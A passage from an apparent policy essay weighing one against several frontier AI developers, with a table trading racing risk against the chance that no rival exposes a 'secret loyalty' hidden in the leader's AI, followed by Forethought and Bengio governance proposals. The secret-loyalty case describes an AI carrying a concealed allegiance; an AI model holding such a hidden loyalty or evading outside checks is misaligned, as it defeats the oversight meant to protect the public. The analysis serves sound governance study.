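The table combines these effects in a rough calculation. The harm from racing is the risk of disaster in the 2013 model when enmity and maximum capability are both 1 and nobody knows who is ahead. The harm from unchecked power is the chance that no rival exposes a secret loyalty in the leader's AI, if each rival independently has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The last two columns add the harms, and lower scores are better.

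| Developers | Harm from racing | Harm from unchecked power | Total, equal weights | Total if racing counts 25% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.09 |

With equal weights, five developers are best. If racing counts a little more, the best number drops straight to one. The weights are invented, so neither answer is a recommendation. But the result is a reason to doubt that a compromise of two or three developers must be safer than either extreme, since two developers are enough for a full race but provide only one outside check.

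Some proposals fall between a single project and several independent ones. Forethought suggests a central project that would only train base models and test their safety. It would share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several developers could continue, but each would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a coalition of projects that coordinate their work. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than whether there is one project or several.

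These designs also have drawbacks. Forethought suggests preventing a leader from dominating everyone by requiring it to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one. That would limit the leader's power, but it would also keep competitors close behind. In the 2013 model, that closeness makes a race dangerous when everyone knows the ranking.

Supporters of a single project would need to show that it would lengthen the American lead even after China responded, and that its leaders would use the extra time to slow down. They would also need a way to enforce limits on the project once it was more powerful than anyone else. Supporters of several projects would need to show that governments can make all of them meet strict safety and security standards, and that rivals catch serious faults that independent evaluators would miss. The new standards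 body could provide some evidence on the last point if it published what each company's testers found before release and what outside evaluators found in the same models.
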